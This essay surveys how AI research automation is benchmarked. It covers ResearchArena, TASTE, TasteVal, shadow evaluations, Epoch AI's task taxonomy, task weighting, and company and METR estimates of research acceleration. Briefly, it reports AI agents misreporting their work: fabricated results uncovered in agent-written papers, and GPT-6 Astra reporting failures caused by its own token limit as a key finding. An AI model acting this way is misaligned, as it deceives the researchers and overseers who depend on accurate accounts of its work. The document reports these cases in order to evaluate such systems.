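*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) introduced ResearchArena in May 2026. The researchers had agents write 117 papers, then evaluated them using an automated system called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, peer review that also examined each paper's artifacts (its code and results), and human inspection. Scores fell sharply when the review included the artifacts, which exposed fabricated results among other failures. The researchers concluded that the automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". In InnovationEval, too, the write-ups looked better than the work behind them.

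### TASTE: do models prefer the proposals that researchers prefer?

A proposal is harder to judge before anyone has run the experiments, because there are no results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would rate higher.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The team then had pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, some of which came from misreading the text, and revise their scores. Agreement among those who were strongly confident rose to 68 percent. The team kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal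 appeared, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers on these pairs an estimated 77 percent of the time.

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60 percent, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's score could also be luck, because guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five points, and the best of 19 guessers could easily score near 60 percent. However, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning effort.

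Part of the difficulty may come from how the team posed the question. Each proposal responded to a prompt, and the rubric told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well the proposal answered it. The models dwelt on this anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts but, judging by its overall score, on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

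A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgements, and that the researchers agreed with each other better than chance only after doing so. The reply accepted both points but argued that varying a model's reasoning effort was a more principled way to let it think further.

A larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. A model that scored 100 percent would share these researchers' preferences, and those preferences could be wrong about which projects would succeed. TasteVal avoids this problem because each experiment has a measured outcome, but this requires fixing the question in advance. Selecting only clear-cut pairs also leaves out most of the choices researchers face, on which the experts barely agreed.

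### One model, four different verdicts

Differences between models explain some of the contrast between these studies. Opus 5.5, which beat TasteVal's experts, was not included in the main InnovationEval test or the shadow evaluations. But GPT-5.6 Sol was included in all four studies below, and its results differed greatly between them.

| Study | Fixed in advance | Standard of success | GPT-5.6 Sol's result |
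|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Question, data, metric and Coder | Hidden test score of the best expert | Performance multiplier of 0.92 |
| InnovationEval | Aim, baseline and metric | Gain from a published method | 15% of the gain, after adjustment |
| Shadow evaluations | Question | A publishable paper | Nearly all the failures seen with Opus 4.8 |
| TASTE | Two written proposals | Researchers' preferences | Close to guessing |

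The contrast is even sharper for Opus 4.8. As TasteVal's Researcher, it matched the best experts' final scores, with a performance multiplier of 1.01, but in the shadow evaluations it produced two papers that their reviewers rejected outright.

These results are compatible because the model had to make different decisions in each evaluation. In TasteVal, a poor experiment produces a poor score, and the Researcher finds out within hours. An agent in a shadow evaluation has to decide whether a negative result means that the idea is bad or that the dataset was too small, and nothing in the environment corrects it if it is wrong. Fable 5.1's reluctance to repeat experiments did little visible harm in TasteVal, but similar carelessness about evidence was enough to make both shadow papers fail.

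The standards of comparison also differ. TasteVal's experts had the same 40 GPU-hours as the models and did not invent anything. InnovationEval compares an agent with one successful invention, selected after researchers knew it worked. A conference paper represents months of effort. An agent could match a typical expert's week of work and still fall well short of both the invention and the paper.

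Changing one condition at a time would show which of these differences matters most. The messy versions of TasteVal begin to do this by hiding the metric and keeping the rest of the task unchanged. Experts could attempt those versions too, and reviewers could grade the resulting write-ups with and without access to the code.

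## What would a task set have to cover to represent AI research?

GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the experts' results in TasteVal but repeated nearly all the failures seen in the shadow evaluations, because the two tests cover different parts of a researcher's job. A benchmark meant to represent AI research as a whole would need enough tasks from every part to support a conclusion.

### Six ways in which tasks can differ

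Designers often call a benchmark diverse because its tasks come from many subjects. Tasks can also differ in the stage of research they test, the output they require, the computing power they use, how long they take and how clearly they state the goal.

| | MLE-bench | PostTrainBench | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject area | 75 problems with images, text, tables and audio | Small language models | Two questions, on personas and on tables of data |
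| Stage of research | Building and tuning a predictor | Gathering data and training | Everything after the choice of question |
| Output | A file of predictions | A trained model | A paper |
| Computing power | One GPU | One H100 | A limited amount of GPU credit |
| Length | Up to 24 hours | Ten hours | Six days |
| Goal | A fixed metric | A fixed metric | Work worth publishing |

MLE-bench has by far the widest range of subjects, but adding another 75 Kaggle contests would broaden only the first row. The shadow evaluations follow a project almost from beginning to end, but they cover only two questions, too few to show how an agent would do on research in general.

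A task set that covers only a narrow range of computing power can make a result look more useful than it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of Claude's part in the company's research, describes agents studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open safety problem. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A benchmark that used only small models would have recorded a near-perfect score without detecting the transfer problem.

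### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

To choose tasks systematically, a designer needs a list of what AI researchers do. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer and information research scientists is too general to help. One of the 15 tasks it lists is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

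Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, proposes a more detailed list for companies that develop the most advanced models. It has over sixty tasks in six categories, which correspond to parts of the research cycle. Each category has inputs and outputs. "Run", the fourth, might begin with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. It has three parts:

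- monitoring training and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting the run back on course;
- keeping large clusters of computers healthy, busy and quick to recover;
- keeping the service that answers users' requests stable and fast.

The researchers split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. They made especially fine distinctions in work that calls for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. They considered organising the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared under every stage.

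Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1: Marginal | Helps occasionally with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
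| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt. It comes from published work and brainstorming, so it may omit or misdescribe things that company researchers do every day, and the ratings are the compilers' own judgement. The list also describes how people do research. AI systems might not need to write memos for one another, and they might make progress in a way that looks nothing like a human research project. A benchmark built from the list could then show slow automation of the old tasks while missing the important change.

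### What the existing benchmarks leave out

The next table compares the main benchmarks with the stages of research that Chan and colleagues describe, from ideas to analysis. It lists Epoch's three kinds of running separately and adds coordination, which Epoch gives as an example of what current tests miss.

| Part of the work | Where benchmarks test it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | TASTE, by comparing written proposals | Choosing a question and living with the outcome |
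| Designing experiments | TasteVal, InnovationEval, ResearchGym, shadow evaluations | Experiments too expensive to repeat |
| Writing and debugging code | MLE-bench, MLGym, RE-Bench, PaperBench and most others | Changes to a company's own code, with a million lines or more |
| Monitoring runs | PostTrainBench and ResearchGym, on single GPUs | Runs that last for weeks on thousands of GPUs |
| Keeping clusters working | None of the main benchmarks | The whole task |
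| Serving models to users | Some tasks in Mini-Frontier-Lab | Keeping a live service running when something fails |
| Analysing results | InnovationEval and shadow evaluations, through the write-ups | Deciding whether to scale up a method on uncertain evidence |
| Coordinating several projects | None of the main benchmarks | The whole task |

Most benchmarks are in the coding row, and many of those that also appear in other rows give the agent a metric to raise. A benchmark can also appear in a row without covering it well. ResearchGym tested monitoring only by accident, when Claude Code spent hours waiting for a training run that had already crashed. That mistake wastes an afternoon on one GPU, but on a cluster of thousands, every hour of delay would cost thousands of dollars. The agent would also have to distinguish a failing machine from a fault in the method, then decide whether to go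 back to a saved copy of the model. According to Chan and colleagues, people handle large runs with rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and there is little data on how well AI can help.

A designer could test part of this cheaply by replaying the logs of old training runs and asking the agent when it would step in. This would show whether the agent notices trouble, but not whether its remedy works. The logs would also have to come from a large developer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) names two main obstacles to benchmarking AI research: the most important work happens inside companies that outsiders can't easily observe, and realistic experiments are expensive.

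Full coverage may matter less if agents that do well on one kind of task usually do well on the rest. Epoch AI finds that benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different subjects, which is why it can combine them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores may be correlated because models have a general ability that improves everything at once, in which case a handful of tasks could indicate progress on untested ones. But companies may instead be working separately on each subject and releasing the improvements together. A skill that no company trains for could then lag far behind without affecting the index.

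Either way, the correlation comes from tasks that have been turned into benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about how well models would coordinate projects or rescue a large training run. It also reflects only how models rank against each other, not how well they perform. In MLS-Bench, the same three models led in two research areas, but the best of them beat the human methods in one area and was well behind them in the other.

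### Which tasks should count most?

Any combined score gives each task a weight, even if the designer takes a simple average. There are at least three defensible ways to choose the weights, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a laboratory divides its work into three parts and rates two agents on Epoch's scale. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the work | Share of researchers' hours | Share of effect on progress | Agent A | Agent B |
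|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 60% | 30% | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring runs | 25% | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| Choosing experiments and judging results | 15% | 50% | 1 | 3 |

Weighted by hours, agent A scores 0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 = 4.15 and agent B scores 3, so A looks close to automating the laboratory. Weighted by effect on progress, A scores 2.8 and falls behind B. Each agent's lowest rating shows what still blocks full automation. That rating is 1 for A and 3 for B, so by this measure A is far from full automation.

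Hours are the easiest weights to measure because companies can record how researchers spend their time, but automation changes how that time is divided. If another tool made coding almost instantaneous, monitoring would take up 62.5 percent of the remaining hours and judgement 37.5 percent. With those weights, A scores 2.88 and B still scores 3, so B now ranks above A even though neither agent has changed. Averaging the ratings also assumes that every step on the scale is equally important, but only the step from 4 to 5 removes the human supervisor.

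The effect on progress is closer to what governments want to know, but nobody has measured it well. That effect depends on how far researchers can make up for slow work in one part of a project with fast work in another. A LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, covers the strictest case, in which they can't do so at all. In that case, a team that spends half its time on work other than coding can at most double its output by coding faster.

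Anthropic's figures don't fit that model. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) puts the increase at over 45 times for the third quarter. Under a strict bottleneck, with no wasted code, a 45-fold rise is possible only if engineers had previously spent less than about 2 percent of their time on anything but coding, which is hard to believe. Either code that is quick to produce can replace some of the other work, for example by letting engineers test more ideas instead of choosing among them carefully, or much of the new code adds little. Anthropic lends some support to the second explanation, noting that staff now use Claude for exploratory tools and clean-up jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

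Experts also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress by making its staff more productive would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain of about 40 times, and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough if it means people complete each successive step of their work five times as fast. Because the estimates differ so much, a designer who weights tasks by their effect on progress should publish the score under several sets of weights.

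### Many cheap tasks or a few deep ones

A single run of the OpenRSI Index's largest post-training task costs more than $50,000, enough to pay for about 5,000 runs of TML-bench's four small Kaggle contests. That many runs would show precisely how well an agent works with small tables of data, but the post-training task is closer to a real development project, and a single run of it gives only a very imprecise measure of the agent's performance.

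TasteVal's costs are a rough guide to the price of broad coverage at moderate depth. Suppose a designer wrote one problem of TasteVal's size for each of 60 tasks on Epoch's list. TasteVal's average run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, so running a model six times on each problem would cost about $100,000. Hiring two experts per problem, at TasteVal's $9,123 per run, would add a one-time cost of about $1.1 million. Companies and governments could afford this, but one problem per task is a thin sample, and 40 GPU-hours are far too few for the tasks that concern large clusters.

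METR has added longer tasks to its time-horizon suite, but not a wider range of them. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. It stayed with software engineering because success is clear and agents can check their own work. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours on the suite, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

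One sensible compromise is to run quick tasks on every new model and deep tasks on a few, then check whether models that improve on the quick tasks also improve on the deep ones. If they do, the quick tasks can substitute for the deep ones between deep tests. If they don't, the quick tasks measure something else. Designers need to repeat this comparison because developers can train models on tasks that resemble the quick ones.

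### Combining tests, graded projects and records of real use

Some parts of research have no answer that a program can check, however much the designer spends. People can grade those parts by the standards they apply to each other's work. Epoch AI did this with its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, meeting 65 percent of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

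All of those outputs would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted them. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the tested models too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A score of 65 percent therefore doesn't mean the work is 65 percent automated, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

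Drawing tasks from records of real use avoids having to invent them. Anthropic took 129 sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better next step 51 percent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. The results can therefore show that newer models are improving, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

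Each kind of evidence has a weakness that another can help correct. Automatic tests are repeatable but favour problems with a clean metric. Graded projects can include work that requires judgement, but they are slow, and graders disagree. Records of delegated work cover tasks that somebody needed done, but people delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so a rising success rate may partly reflect better choices of what to delegate. If automatic scores rose while results from graded projects and records stayed the same, the most likely explanation would be that the tests had become too easy or too familiar.

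The 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* go beyond tests of ability. The paper's summary sorts them into experiments, staff surveys, records of how research operates, and facts about the organisation, such as the share of research spending that goes to equipment instead of people. Some companies have begun to publish such figures. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracked agents' usage relative to labour costs, how researchers divide their time, the number of experiments they run, and the company's own version of the ECI.

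### Do benchmark scores predict real research?

A benchmark score predicts real research if companies whose agents score higher also make faster progress because of those agents. Outsiders can't check this directly, but several companies now describe how AI affects their own work. Their figures vary greatly depending on what they measured.

| What was measured | Result | How |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of a small training program, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52 times | Automatic test with fixed correctness checks |
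| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Count of lines |
| Output of Anthropic researchers with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, March 2026 | About 4 times | Median estimate in a poll of 130 staff |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of a benchmark index |
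| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, October 2026 | None significant | The company's own assessment |

The first four results are all for Anthropic, and they shrink as the measure broadens from a single well-defined task towards the progress of the whole company. They measure different things at different times, so they can't be used to convert one measure into another. They do show that someone who used the first row to estimate the pace of research would badly overestimate it.

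The staff poll is also weaker evidence than its place in the middle of the table suggests. Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat below 4 times. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR's previous research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

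*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic's September proposal for figures that AI companies should publish, estimates that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still has a human supervisor on the work it "leads", and Epoch's scale uses the word the same way at level 4. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, keeps the word in quotation marks, and it does not mean that Claude did a quarter of the research alone. The figure also does not measure speed. If the 26 percent referred to hours, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else continued at its old pace, projects would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because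 people have to check what it produces.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. A laboratory could therefore consistently report that AI leads a large share of its work and that its overall pace has not changed. Google DeepMind's position may be shifting. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits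 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

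Adding other companies' models to the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Readers have less evidence than METR had for judging between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

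The choice of figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, reads that assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That conclusion would be much harder to defend with an estimate of 1.4. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

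METR's result shows that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks more quickly. Because it is a trend in benchmark scores, it can't show that benchmarks predict real research. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it remains unclear how far this improvement applies to more complex work. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI reported in September that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

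A better test would compare benchmark scores with real work one task at a time. For example, if agents improved on a benchmark for monitoring training runs, a company's records should show engineers stepping in less often on runs of similar difficulty. Hong and colleagues give one small example of scores and real work matching. They removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
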